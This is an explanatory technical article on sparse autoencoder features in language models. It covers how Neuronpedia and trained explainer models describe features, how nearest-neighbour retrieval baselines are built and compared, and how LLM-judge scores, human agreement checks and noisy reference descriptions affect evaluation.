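# Evaluating Natural-Language Descriptions of Sparse Autoencoder Features Against Retrieval Baselines

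## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and how it gets a description

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one, usually a language model, to split its internal activity into parts, called *features*, that a person can understand. One feature may be active on the names of cities and another on legal clauses. A short description in words lets people work with a feature without studying its underlying numbers. An autoencoder for a single layer of a modern language model can have more than a hundred thousand features, so researchers use other language models to write the descriptions. Some of these models work from example texts, while others are trained to take in a feature's vector and write the description directly. To judge how much such a trained model has learned, researchers compare it with a *retrieval baseline*, which finds the most similar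 feature that already has a description and copies that description.

### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention carries information from one token to another, and a feed-forward network transforms the information at each token separately. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

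Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the *residual stream*. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and the output of every earlier layer. Information that one layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, so the vectors after two neighbouring layers should have much in common. The individual numbers in the stream have no special status, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the layers' weights to match would give a model that behaves identically. Anyone looking for meaning in the stream therefore has to look for directions, each a mixture of all 4,096 numbers.

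The feed-forward networks contain natural units called neurons. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define a neuron as one intermediate dimension of such a network and count it as active on a token when its value there is positive. Many neurons respond to unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret a model one neuron at a time. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

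A likely cause of neurons responding to unrelated inputs is *superposition*. Text involves far more distinct things than a network has neurons, so a network can represent each thing with its own combination of neurons. These combinations can overlap because most of the things are absent from any given passage. Bricken and colleagues also give a toy calculation in which sharing a neuron between inputs lowers the loss even without superposition. In it, four equally likely inputs are each followed by a different token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one input, the model predicts that input's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two inputs, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the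 neuron that mixes two unrelated inputs.

### The encoder and the decoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. Let $x$ be the residual-stream vector at one token, with $D$ numbers in it. In the basic form that He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, set out, an encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list of $F$ numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

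$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ and most entries of $f(x)$ zero. The zeros usually come from adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries. Without some pressure toward zeros, the longer list would be no easier to interpret than the original vector.

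The second equation is easier to interpret as a sum:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

A feature is one unit $i$ of this dictionary. Its *activation* $f_i(x)$ is a number that changes from token to token and is usually zero. Its *decoder direction* $d_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is a fixed vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. The *dictionary width* $F$ is the number of features.

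Llama Scope (He et al.) is a set of 256 autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, covering four positions in each of the 32 layers at two widths. The widths are 8 and 32 times the model's 4,096 dimensions, which gives 32,768 and 131,072 features. These autoencoders use a different rule to set activations to zero. During training, they keep only the K largest activations at each token. After training, they use a fixed threshold instead, so whether one feature is active no longer depends on how active the others are. He et al. also rescale every decoder direction to length one, so that the activation alone measures a feature's strength.

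The central experiment on describing features from their vectors, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), uses features from the wider set, which covers the residual stream after each layer. The paper's main text gives 131K features per layer, but an appendix gives 32K. The larger figure must be right, because it matches Llama Scope and is the only one that fits the paper's remark that 1,024 features per layer make up 0.8% of the training data.

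### Descriptions from texts

The older method describes a feature from its activations. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran models and their autoencoders over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they picked 32-token passages, highlighted the tokens on which it was active, noted how strongly, and asked a language model what the passages had in common. One layer-5 feature got the description "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence".

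The choice of passages affects the description. When Paulo and colleagues showed only the strongest examples, the descriptions were concise and specific but missed much of what the feature did at lower strengths. When they sampled from the whole range of strengths, some descriptions became too broad to be informative. The method also needs examples of the feature being active. In a 131K-wide autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features were never active in the 10 million tokens, although that share fell to 1% on text closer to the autoencoder's training data.

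Most researchers take their descriptions ready-made from Neuronpedia, a public website that offers search over 50 million features and other vectors. Its descriptions come from the same general procedure, in several versions. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* shows a language model the token on which the feature is most active, with a window of 24 tokens around it. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* adds the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, explains that this version also gives the model a separate list of the tokens that come immediately after the most active one. That list helps with features that have more to do with what comes next than with the current token. One such feature is active just before the number 8. The site's older method labelled it "citation numbers", even with a strong model doing the writing, while the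 newer one gave "say 8". (The feature came from a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder.)

Some labels are wrong. Li and colleagues found a Llama feature that is active on phrases like "rather than" and "not", but Neuronpedia describes it as "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". These errors matter because researchers use Neuronpedia's description as the *reference description*, the correct answer against which they grade every other description. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider the quality uneven enough to need filtering. Before training on a Neuronpedia description, they have a language model check that the example texts share a coherent pattern, that the description is specific, and that the examples support it.

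### Descriptions from vectors

The newer route starts from the feature's vector and shows the describing model no texts at all. An *explainer model* is a language model trained to take a vector as input and write its description. Li and colleagues write a prompt that asks what a feature means at a given layer, and insert the feature's vector at the point where the vector of an ordinary token would go. They then train the explainer on the Neuronpedia description, minimising

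$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{v,\ell}\,\big[\log p(E \mid v, \ell)\big]$$

where $v$ is the vector, $\ell$ the layer and $E$ the description. The explainer can be a copy of the model under study or another model altogether. If its vectors have a different length, it gets an extra matrix that converts from one size to the other. An earlier method, SelfIE, also inserts a vector into a prompt, but uses a model with no training for the task.

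Meng and colleagues do something similar later in the network. They add the decoder direction to the residual stream partway up, scaled to the size of the vectors already there, and train only the layers above. Freezing the lower layers preserves the space in which the decoder directions have meaning. With Gemma 3 27B, the model's descriptions agreed with the reference for 1.6% of one set of test features before training and 36.4% after training on 1,500 examples.

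Once trained, an explainer describes a new feature from one short prompt, without searching millions of tokens for passages. This is a large practical advantage if the descriptions are good, but the approach also has a difficulty that the text-based method does not.

### Reading a vector or recalling a neighbour

Suppose the training data include a feature described as "city names", and a test feature has a very similar direction. The explainer correctly answers "city names". It may have learned how directions in the model's space correspond to meanings, in which case it should also be able to describe features unlike any in its training data. Or it may have stored its training examples and returned the description of the nearest one. Both methods give the same answer here, so the score doesn't distinguish them.

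In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the explainer could rely heavily on recall. They hold out 50 features per layer for testing, 1,550 in all (Neuronpedia had nothing for layer 3). The full training set has about four million features, given that 1,024 features per layer make up 0.8% of it. Holding out the test features keeps the explainer from seeing the exact answers during training, but it does not remove the test features' near neighbours from the training set.

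A retrieval baseline finds the training feature whose vector is most similar to the new feature's and outputs that training feature's description. Li and colleagues present it as a rough estimate of how well an explainer would do if it had only learned to memorise and interpolate its training data. If an explainer does no better than the baseline, its score is no evidence that it has learned anything more.

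Image captioning researchers met the same problem a decade earlier. Several groups had trained networks to caption photographs, using a dataset of 82,783 training images with five human captions each. In *Language Models for Image Captioning*, Devlin, Cheng and colleagues (2015) tested how well copying captions from similar training images would work. They scored the results with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a caption shares with human-written ones. Copying a random caption from the single most similar image gave a poor score of 11.2. Pooling the captions of the 90 most similar images and choosing the one that overlapped most with the others gave 26.0, slightly above two trained systems. One was a recurrent network that wrote captions directly from image features. The other detected likely words, built sentences from them, and ranked the sentences by how well they matched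 the image.

| System | BLEU | Judged at least as good as a human caption | Captions already in the training data | BLEU, fifth of images least like training | BLEU, fifth most like training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, 90 neighbours | 26.0 | 27.6% | 100% | 18.4 | 33.2 |
| Recurrent network | 25.7 | 29.0% | 60.3% | 18.8 | 32.0 |
| Word detector and ranking | 25.7 | 34.0% | 30.0% | 20.9 | 29.9 |

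The recurrent network could in principle write any caption, but three out of five of its captions were already in its training data, and its scores were similar to those of copying throughout. The word-detecting system scored lower than copying on familiar images and higher on unfamiliar ones, and people clearly preferred it. Its overall BLEU score reflected neither the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images nor people's preference.

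A retrieval baseline can also be weak for reasons unrelated to the limits of recall. In *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning*, Devlin, Gupta and colleagues (2015) got a BLEU score of only 9.0 when they found neighbours using a coarse summary of contours and textures, compared with 26.0 using features from a network tuned on captions. Pooling raised the score from 11.2 to 26.0, which is even more relevant to autoencoder features because the baseline of Li and colleagues copies from one neighbour. An explainer that beats that baseline could still be recalling, but from many neighbours at once. Pooling may help less with features because they usually come with one description each, while the captioners had five per image to choose from.

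Two automatic scores are used to evaluate feature descriptions, as BLEU was for captions. The *judge score* is a language model's rating of how closely a description matches the reference description. The *simulator score* is the correlation between a feature's true activations and those that a language model predicts from the description. Meng and colleagues grade their explainer by agreement with Neuronpedia, but note that this agreement does not establish that a description is correct.

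## Building a baseline that borrows the description of the most similar feature

A retrieval baseline needs no training, only a collection of features that already have descriptions. One of them might be feature 12 at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has the description "references to specific individuals and their relationships or history" on Neuronpedia. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, wrote it. The site's examples for the feature come from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens in all. The feature's vector and its description make one pair. Given many such pairs, the procedure has five steps:

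1. Collect the pairs for every layer under study.
2. Set some features aside for testing. Their descriptions become the reference descriptions.
3. Put the vectors of all the remaining features, the training set, into one table, and note each feature's layer.
4. Compute the inner product of a test feature's vector with every vector in the table, by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.
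5. Find the training feature with the largest inner product and output its description word for word.

Li and colleagues write this as a formula. Let $S_{\text{train}}$ be the training features, $S_{\text{train},\ell}$ the training features from layer $\ell$, and $D$ the function that looks up a training feature's description. For a test vector $v$ from layer $\ell$, all-layer retrieval and same-layer retrieval are

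$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}(v) = D\Big(\arg\max_{v_i \in S_{\text{train}}} \langle v_i, v\rangle\Big)$$

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{same}}(v,\ell) = D\Big(\arg\max_{v_i \in S_{\text{train},\ell}} \langle v_i, v\rangle\Big)$$

The same-layer and all-layer versions of the baseline differ only in their pool of candidates. The all-layer pool contains every same-layer candidate, so its best inner product is always at least as large. A larger inner product doesn't guarantee a better description, but on held-out features the all-layer descriptions are somewhat better on average.

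### The size of the pool

Li and colleagues hold out 50 features per layer for testing. If every feature has a description, that leaves 131,022 training features in each of 31 layers, or just over four million in total.

A pool of this size is still small enough to search exactly, without the approximate methods that much larger collections require. With 4,096 numbers per vector and two bytes per number, the whole table takes up about 33 gigabytes. Comparing all 1,550 test features with every candidate requires about 26 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds.

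The figure of four million assumes 131,072 features per layer, not the 32K that appears in the paper's appendix and in one remark in its main text. Two other figures in the paper fit only the larger dictionary:

| Figure in the paper | With 131,072 features per layer | With 32,768 features per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 features per layer are 0.8% of the training features | 0.78% | 3.1% |
| 1,024 per layer is over a hundred times fewer than the full set | 128 times fewer | 32 times fewer |

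The smaller number is probably that of the narrower Llama Scope set.

A baseline rebuilt from a dictionary with 32,768 features per layer would have about one million candidates instead of four million, and the nearest one would usually be further away. Retrieval scores fall as the pool shrinks, but not steeply. When Li and colleagues cut the training set to 1,024 features per layer, both versions of the baseline kept 55% of their full-data score.

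### An example in two dimensions

In a small example, the test feature comes from layer 10 and has the vector (0.8, 0.6). The training set has three features, two from layer 10 and one from layer 11. All the vectors have length one, so the inner product of any two equals the cosine of the angle between them.

| Training vector | Layer | Description | Inner product with (0.8, 0.6) | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
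| (1, 0) | 10 | names of countries | 0.80 | 37° |
| (0, 1) | 10 | verbs of motion | 0.60 | 53° |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 11 | bodies of water | 0.96 | 16° |

Same-layer retrieval outputs "names of countries" because (1, 0) is the closer of the two layer-10 vectors. All-layer retrieval outputs "bodies of water". The test feature and similarity measure are the same in both cases, so the outputs differ only because the pools differ. The similarity calculation can't establish which output is right. All-layer retrieval does better if the reference description is "rivers and lakes", and same-layer retrieval does better if it is "European nations".

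The procedure also returns a description for every test feature, however poor the match. If "verbs of motion" were the only description in the training set, retrieval would output it for this test feature and every other one.

### Inner product or cosine

Outside this tidy example, vectors can have different lengths, and the inner product depends on length as well as direction:

$$\langle v_i, v\rangle = \lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert \cos\theta_i$$

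The length of the test vector, $\lVert v\rVert$, multiplies every candidate's score by the same amount, so it never changes which candidate scores highest, but a candidate's own length can change this when scores are inner products. Stretching (1, 0) to (1.5, 0) raises its inner product with the test vector from 0.80 to 1.2. This exceeds the layer-11 feature's 0.96, so all-layer retrieval switches to "names of countries". The cosine is still 0.80 because the direction has not changed.

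For decoder directions, such a switch would result from an arbitrary choice of scale. A feature adds $f_i(x)\,d_i$ to the reconstruction, and halving the direction $d_i$ while doubling the activation $f_i(x)$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The length of a decoder direction is therefore not evidence of what the feature means.

Llama Scope avoids the problem because its finished decoder directions all have length one. Ranking by inner product therefore gives the same neighbour as ranking by cosine, and so does ranking by ordinary distance, because $\lVert v_i - v\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\langle v_i, v\rangle$ for vectors of length one. The lengths can differ during training, so the rule that keeps the K largest activations first multiplies each activation by the length of its direction.

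With any other dictionary, it is safer to divide each vector by its length first. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) does this to all its vectors. It trains a small adapter to convert a feature's vector into an input that an unchanged language model can put into words.

The test vector need not be a feature at all. Li and colleagues also run the baseline on full activations (the whole residual-stream vector at one token) and on activation differences (that vector minus the one for a matched input with one fact changed). A full activation brings a complication that normalising does not fix. It is roughly the decoder's offset plus a sum of active features, so its inner product with a candidate direction $d_i$ is roughly

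$$\langle b_{\text{dec}}, d_i\rangle + \sum_j f_j(x)\,\langle d_j, d_i\rangle$$

The first term is an offset shared by every token in the layer, so it raises the score of any candidate that points along it, whatever the text is about. The offset cancels when one activation is subtracted from another. For full activations, one remedy is to subtract the layer's average activation before searching. Pepper and colleagues subtract an average this way to make vectors for 49,637 Wikipedia topics from prompts of the form "Tell me about [topic]".

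### How close is close

In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. The best of four million random candidates would reach only about 0.08. Real features are not random directions, so their nearest neighbours should usually be closer than that. But if the winning cosine is around 0.08, the copied description is hardly better than one chosen at random. The description alone doesn't show whether the cosine was 0.08 or 0.96, so the baseline should store the winning cosine with each description.

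The cosine similarity expected by chance depends on how many dimensions the vectors spread across. Pepper and colleagues found that autoencoder features span nearly the whole activation space, while their Wikipedia topic vectors had over 90% of their variance in about 200 dimensions. Among 50,000 random directions in a 200-dimensional space, the best match for a given vector would have a cosine of about 0.3. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore only weak evidence that two topic vectors are similar, though it would be strong evidence for two autoencoder features.

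### Encoder or decoder vectors

Each feature has an encoder vector, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, that determines when the feature is active, and a decoder direction that determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Descriptions mostly concern when a feature is active, which seems to favour searching with encoder vectors.

An encoder vector can differ from the direction its feature represents, because features overlap and the encoder has to detect its own feature without responding to others that point partly the same way. Pepper and colleagues give a similar reason for using decoder vectors. They say that decoder vectors represent directions in activation space directly, while training shapes encoder vectors for sparse reconstruction and may preserve less of their interpretable structure.

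Li and colleagues describe $v$ as a member of the learned dictionary, which in this field normally means a decoder direction. However, they define a feature's activation as the inner product of $v$ with the residual stream, which is closer to what an encoder vector does. The decoder reading is more likely, and it also fits their tests on full activations, since an autoencoder rebuilds activations from decoder directions.

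The choice also affects vector length. When Llama Scope shrinks a decoder direction to length one, it multiplies the feature's encoder vector by the old decoder length so that a larger activation compensates. Nothing makes the encoder vectors equally long, so a baseline that searched them by inner product would favour features with longer ones. It should use cosine similarity instead.

The baseline should receive the same vector as the explainer. Otherwise, a gap between their scores could come from the difference in inputs rather than from what the explainer learned.

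### One neighbour or several

A baseline that copies from a single neighbour can give a bad answer even when the neighbour is a good match, because that neighbour's description may be vague or mistaken. As with the pooling used in image captioning, the baseline could instead take, say, the ten nearest training features and output the description closest in meaning to the other nine.

It is unclear whether this would help. Ten captions of similar beach photographs mostly mention the beach, but ten neighbouring features may have ten unrelated descriptions. In the two-dimensional example, the two nearest candidates are "bodies of water" and "names of countries", and neither represents a consensus. A language model could merge them into "geographical terms", which might be a better answer. But that phrase is not in the training set, and a baseline that writes new phrases would no longer measure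 how well copying works.

The baseline could also treat the descriptions of several neighbours as separate attempts and count only the best. Li and colleagues report the best of five attempts for SelfIE, the method that uses an untrained model, but give their retrieval baseline only one. Pepper and colleagues showed that extra attempts raise a score even when they contain no new information. They asked a language model to write texts matching a description and counted how many activated the feature. The average was 36.6% with six copies of a Llama Scope feature's existing description, and 41.1% with the original and five paraphrases to choose from.

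For this reason Pepper and colleagues give every method six candidates. They score the candidates once to pick the best, then score that one again with fresh random draws and report the second score. The first score would be inflated, because the highest of six scores tends to be high partly by chance, even if the candidates are identical. A retrieval baseline could follow the same protocol, using the descriptions of six neighbours as its candidates.

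If the judge score picks the best of the six, this method can't be used to describe new features, because the judge compares each candidate with a reference description and a feature that nobody has described yet has none. The best score would then be an upper limit on what copying from those neighbours could achieve.

### Comparing activations instead of vectors

Two features could also count as similar if they are active on the same tokens. Unlike all-layer retrieval, this measure doesn't assume that a direction means the same thing in different layers. Li and colleagues use a similar measure to compare models. They take the texts on which a feature is most active and correlate the feature's activations in one model with those in another. The same calculation would work for two features in one model.

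If activation is simply the inner product of the feature's vector with the residual stream, the correlation between features $i$ and $j$ in the same layer has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{corr}(a_i, a_j) = \frac{v_i^\top \Sigma\, v_j}{\sqrt{v_i^\top \Sigma\, v_i}\,\sqrt{v_j^\top \Sigma\, v_j}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the residual stream, which records how much each coordinate varies across texts and how the coordinates vary together. This measure is the cosine with more weight on coordinates that vary more. It equals the ordinary cosine when all coordinates vary equally and independently.

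The weighting can change which feature is the nearest neighbour. Suppose that in layer 10 of the example the second coordinate varies three times as much as the first, and the two are uncorrelated. The test feature's activations then correlate at 0.91 with those of "verbs of motion" and only 0.41 with those of "names of countries". The nearest neighbour by correlation is therefore "verbs of motion", whereas same-layer retrieval by cosine chose "names of countries".

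In a real autoencoder, the formula is only an approximation, because the encoder's threshold sets most activations to zero. Measuring the true correlations requires running the model on a large body of text, and features that are never active in that text would have no neighbours.

A more basic objection to using activations here is that the explainer receives a vector and no texts. A baseline that uses activations could outperform the explainer just because it has this extra information, so its score would not estimate how far the explainer could get by recalling its training data. Activation similarity is better suited to estimating how good a description one could get by copying if vectors were not the only evidence.

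### Near-duplicates across the split

Neighbouring layers have similar residual streams, so they are a likely source of the close copies that remain in the training set after the split. For example, a feature for city names at layer 10 may have a close copy at layer 11. If the layer-10 feature is in the test set, its copy is almost certainly in the training set, because Li and colleagues hold out only 50 of the 131,072 features in each layer.

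Dictionaries of different widths can cause the same problem within a layer. Pepper and colleagues combine the 32,768-feature and 131,072-feature Llama Scope dictionaries in one dataset. Both dictionaries decompose the same activations, so some features in one should closely resemble features in the other.

A near-duplicate of a test feature in the training set helps both the explainer, which has trained on it, and the baseline, which can retrieve its description. Comparing the two methods therefore becomes less informative as near-duplicates become more common. If every test feature had a near-duplicate with an equally good description, both methods would score near the top, and readers could not tell from the scores whether the explainer had learned to interpret unfamiliar directions.

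Pepper and colleagues provide indirect evidence on how common useful copies are. They trained adapters of several sizes on Llama Scope features from layer 19, using both dictionaries. The largest had 16.8 million trainable parameters and could apply any linear map to the vector. Its loss was 0.64 on its training features but 1.74 on held-out ones, and they compare what it learned to a lookup table. An adapter with only 4,097 parameters, far too few to store thousands of descriptions, had a held-out loss of 1.79.

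The large adapter treats similar vectors similarly, so it would give a close copy of a memorised feature nearly the same output. If most held-out features had close copies with the same descriptions, memorising should have lowered the held-out loss much further. Useful copies therefore seem uncommon within a single layer. The evidence is not conclusive, because the loss also penalises correct descriptions that use different words, and the evidence does not cover copies in neighbouring layers.

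Features with different vectors can have the same description. In another set of features that Pepper and colleagues use, 51 have the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet". If one of them is in the test set and retrieval picks any of the other 50, the copied description matches the reference word for word, even if the two features have little in common. For the one feature they examined, the label was nearly useless, since only 2% of texts written to match it activated the feature. The figure was 100% for the adapter's description, which was about event listeners and callback functions in code.

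A stricter split would remove every training feature whose cosine similarity with any test feature exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the two-dimensional example loses "bodies of water", and all-layer retrieval returns "names of countries" instead. The explainer would need to be retrained on the reduced set; otherwise, it would still benefit from near-duplicates that the baseline could no longer use.

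A check that takes less work keeps the same split, sorts the test features into bands by cosine similarity to their nearest training feature, and compares the explainer with the baseline in each band, much as the captioning researchers compared familiar and unfamiliar images. If the explainer is ahead only where the nearest neighbour is close, it may just be better at choosing among neighbours. A lead on features with no close neighbour would be harder to explain as copying.

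## Scoring a description against a reference description

The retrieval baseline and the trained explainer each output a short phrase, and the easiest way to grade it is to compare it with the reference description. For the judge score, Li and colleagues have OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini rate how similar the two phrases are. Exact matching would be too strict, since "city names" and "names of cities" mean the same thing.

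The judge sees both phrases and returns a whole number from 1 to 5. Its prompt contains five rated examples:

| Description to grade | Reference description | Rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| mentions of cooking recipes | references to financial transactions | 1 | 0 |
| mentions of dogs and cats | references to farm animals | 2 | 0.25 |
| mentions of sunny weather and rain | references to climate conditions | 3 | 0.5 |
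| mentions of jazz musicians and concerts | references to music | 4 | 0.75 |
| mentions of Shakespeare's plays | references to works by Shakespeare | 5 | 1 |

The score is the rating minus one, divided by four. Li and colleagues average it over the held-out features and multiply by 100.

The judge is prompted to assess whether the description accurately describes when the feature activates. But its input contains no texts, activations or vectors, so it can only compare the description with the reference. A description that repeats the reference word for word scores 100 even if the reference is wrong.

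### Near misses

Li and colleagues tell the judge to choose 5 if it is unsure between 4 and 5. This keeps good paraphrases from losing marks over wording, but it also gives full marks to some descriptions that are slightly inaccurate. The two ratings are hard to tell apart, since "Jazz musicians and concerts" and "Shakespeare's plays" are both narrower than their references, yet one gets a 4 and the other a 5.

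Retrieval is likely to produce many borderline cases because it copies the description of a different but related feature. In the two-dimensional example, all-layer retrieval returned "bodies of water" for a feature whose reference might be "rivers and lakes". A judge could reasonably hesitate between 4 and 5, and under the instruction it would then give a 5, the top score.

The explainer also has near misses, so the instruction favours retrieval only if retrieval has more of them. Suppose 20% of retrieved descriptions and 10% of the explainer's are borderline, and the judge would have given them all a 4 without the instruction. The instruction then adds 5 points to retrieval's score and 2.5 to the explainer's, which narrows the gap by 2.5 points. The explainer actually scores 76.2 and all-layer retrieval scores 58.5. For the instruction alone to have created that 17.7-point lead, the explainer's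 share of borderline cases would have to be about 71 percentage points higher than retrieval's.

Because the scoring gives partial credit, very different sets of ratings can produce the same average. A method would score 50 if all its descriptions were "somewhat related", or if half were exactly right and the rest completely wrong. Retrieval's 58.5 could reflect either pattern, and would be easier to interpret if the paper also gave the share of features at each rating.

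### Agreement with a human annotator

To validate the judge, Li and colleagues sampled 200 test features and grouped them into 100 pairs. For each pair, a human annotator who had not seen the examples before decided which of the two predictions matched its reference better, or called them equally good. The annotator compared predictions instead of rating them because a person and a model might use the five-point scale differently.

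The judge's scores implied the same preference as the annotator's in 64 of the 100 pairs and the opposite preference in three. In the other 33, either the judge or the annotator, but not both, must have rated the pair a tie.

The paper's main text reports 81.25% human agreement. This figure includes partial credit for near-agreement, so it is not the share of ratings that the judge got right. If the annotator called two predictions equally good and the judge scored them 1 and 0.75, the pair counted as 0.75 correct. If the judge's scores differed by 0.5, the pair counted as half correct. The 64 exact agreements contributed 64 points, and the 36 disagreements contributed the other 17.25, or almost half a point each.

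A test of preferences also can't detect a judge whose scores are too high overall. If the judge rated every description one step too high, its preferences would stay the same as long as no score was capped at the maximum. The low rate of direct opposition is weak evidence by itself, because a judge that gave every description the same score would never oppose the annotator. The validation gives some support for using the judge to rank descriptions, but it doesn't show that a score of 76 means 76% of them are correct. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 64% runs from about 54% to 73%.

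With only one annotator, it is hard to tell whether 64% is good. If two people would agree on only 70% of these pairs, the judge is doing nearly as well as a person. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used two annotators to check a different judge, which decides whether strengthening a feature had a particular effect on a model's writing. The annotators independently labelled the same 191 texts and agreed on 93% of them. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.85. The judge's labels matched the first annotator's 92% of the time. That task is easier because the answer is yes or no. The first annotator could also see the judge's note on the expected effect, which may have raised the agreement.

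The annotator can be wrong as well. If a judge and an annotator each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, they agree on only 82%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that scoring against human labels as if they were the truth measures agreement with the annotator instead of correctness. Researchers can correct for this if they know the annotator's error rates, which they can't determine from a single set of labels.

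### Outputs that scored zero

Li and colleagues also examined 100 of the explainer's outputs that the judge had scored 0, and looked for the cause of each low score:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Poor reference description | 43.5% |
| Judge error | 11% |
| Feature too rarely active to describe well | 18% |
| Other explainer error | 27% |

(The shares add up to 99.5%, and the text also gives the last one as 27.7%.)

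The poor references include vague descriptions and wrong ones. For the feature that is active on "rather than" and "not", the explainer wrote "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts". This fits the feature well, but the reference describes computational or algorithmic terms. The judge was right to call the two descriptions unrelated, and a better judge would have given the same score.

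The judge errors were cases where the reference was adequate but the judge rejected a prediction over a slight difference. The rarely active features were active less than 0.001% of the time, which leaves few examples to base a description on.

Li and colleagues emphasise that only 27% of the zero scores reflect genuine explainer failures, but they also classify the rarely active features as explainer errors, which brings the total to 45%. A bad description may be excusable when the feature rarely activates, but it would still mislead anyone who relied on it.

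The audit gives a rough limit on how much the explainer's score could rise. Its average is 76.2, so at most 23.8% of its outputs can have scored zero. If the audited sample is typical, giving full marks to every output that scored zero because of a poor reference or a judge error would raise the score by at most 13 points. The baseline's score would rise too, because some retrieved descriptions must also have scored zero against poor references, but Li and colleagues did not audit the baseline's zeros.

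They also did not audit high scores, so they did not count the undeserved ones. The explainer was trained on Neuronpedia's descriptions, and retrieval copies them, so either could reproduce a mistake that also appears in the reference. If the explainer had described the "rather than" feature as "computational terms", it would have received a high score for a wrong description.

### Correcting for judge errors

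Undeserved high scores can distort a comparison between two methods. To simplify, suppose every description is either right or wrong, and a share $\theta$ are right. Let $q_1$ be the share of right descriptions that the judge accepts (its *sensitivity*) and $q_0$ the share of wrong ones that it rejects (its *specificity*). A formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) then gives the expected share of descriptions that the judge accepts:

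$$(q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta + (1-q_0)$$

Suppose 60% of the explainer's descriptions are right and 40% of the baseline's. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 would accept 66% of the explainer's descriptions and 54% of the baseline's. The explainer still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12.

The ranking of the two methods can change if the judge accepts one method's wrong descriptions more often than the other's. Retrieval's wrong descriptions, for example, may be near misses that are easy to accept. If the judge's specificity were 0.9 for the explainer and only 0.6 for retrieval, it would accept 58% of the explainer's descriptions and 60% of retrieval's, so the worse method would score slightly higher.

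*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from items that both people and the judge have labelled. An audit of zero scores can't provide either figure, because each depends on descriptions the judge accepted as well as ones it rejected. A more useful audit would sample outputs from both the explainer and the baseline at every rating, and have people check them against the texts that activate each feature.

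### How often reference descriptions are wrong

Bad references are more common among zero scores than among all features, because a bad reference makes a zero more likely. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features of an autoencoder for layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the texts that most activated the feature had no clear common pattern. For the other 45, they judged the Neuronpedia description accurate for 23 (11.5% of the sample) and inaccurate for 22.

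In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a much higher share in a different dictionary, with 16,384 features from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. They built a tool that helps people sort features by whether their descriptions fit and, if not, why. Three experts used it separately, and the share of features they found well explained was between 45% and 51%. Most of the failures were features active on a mixture of unrelated texts. No wording could describe these well, so a better description writer would not help.

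The estimate from *DECODE* is rough. Each expert gave a final category to only about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended those decisions to the rest. Kim and colleagues checked the results on 233 features that one of them had labelled with help from a language model. They used macro-F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that gives every category equal weight. The experts' labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65, but the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The 233 features were harder than average, because the tool is designed to pick ambiguous ones for people to inspect.

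These two studies suggest that any experiment with unfiltered references will include many features for which matching the reference is not a sign of success. They can't show how noisy the references for Llama Scope are, because they used different models and dictionaries, and *DECODE* considered descriptions from three language models per feature instead of one from Neuronpedia.

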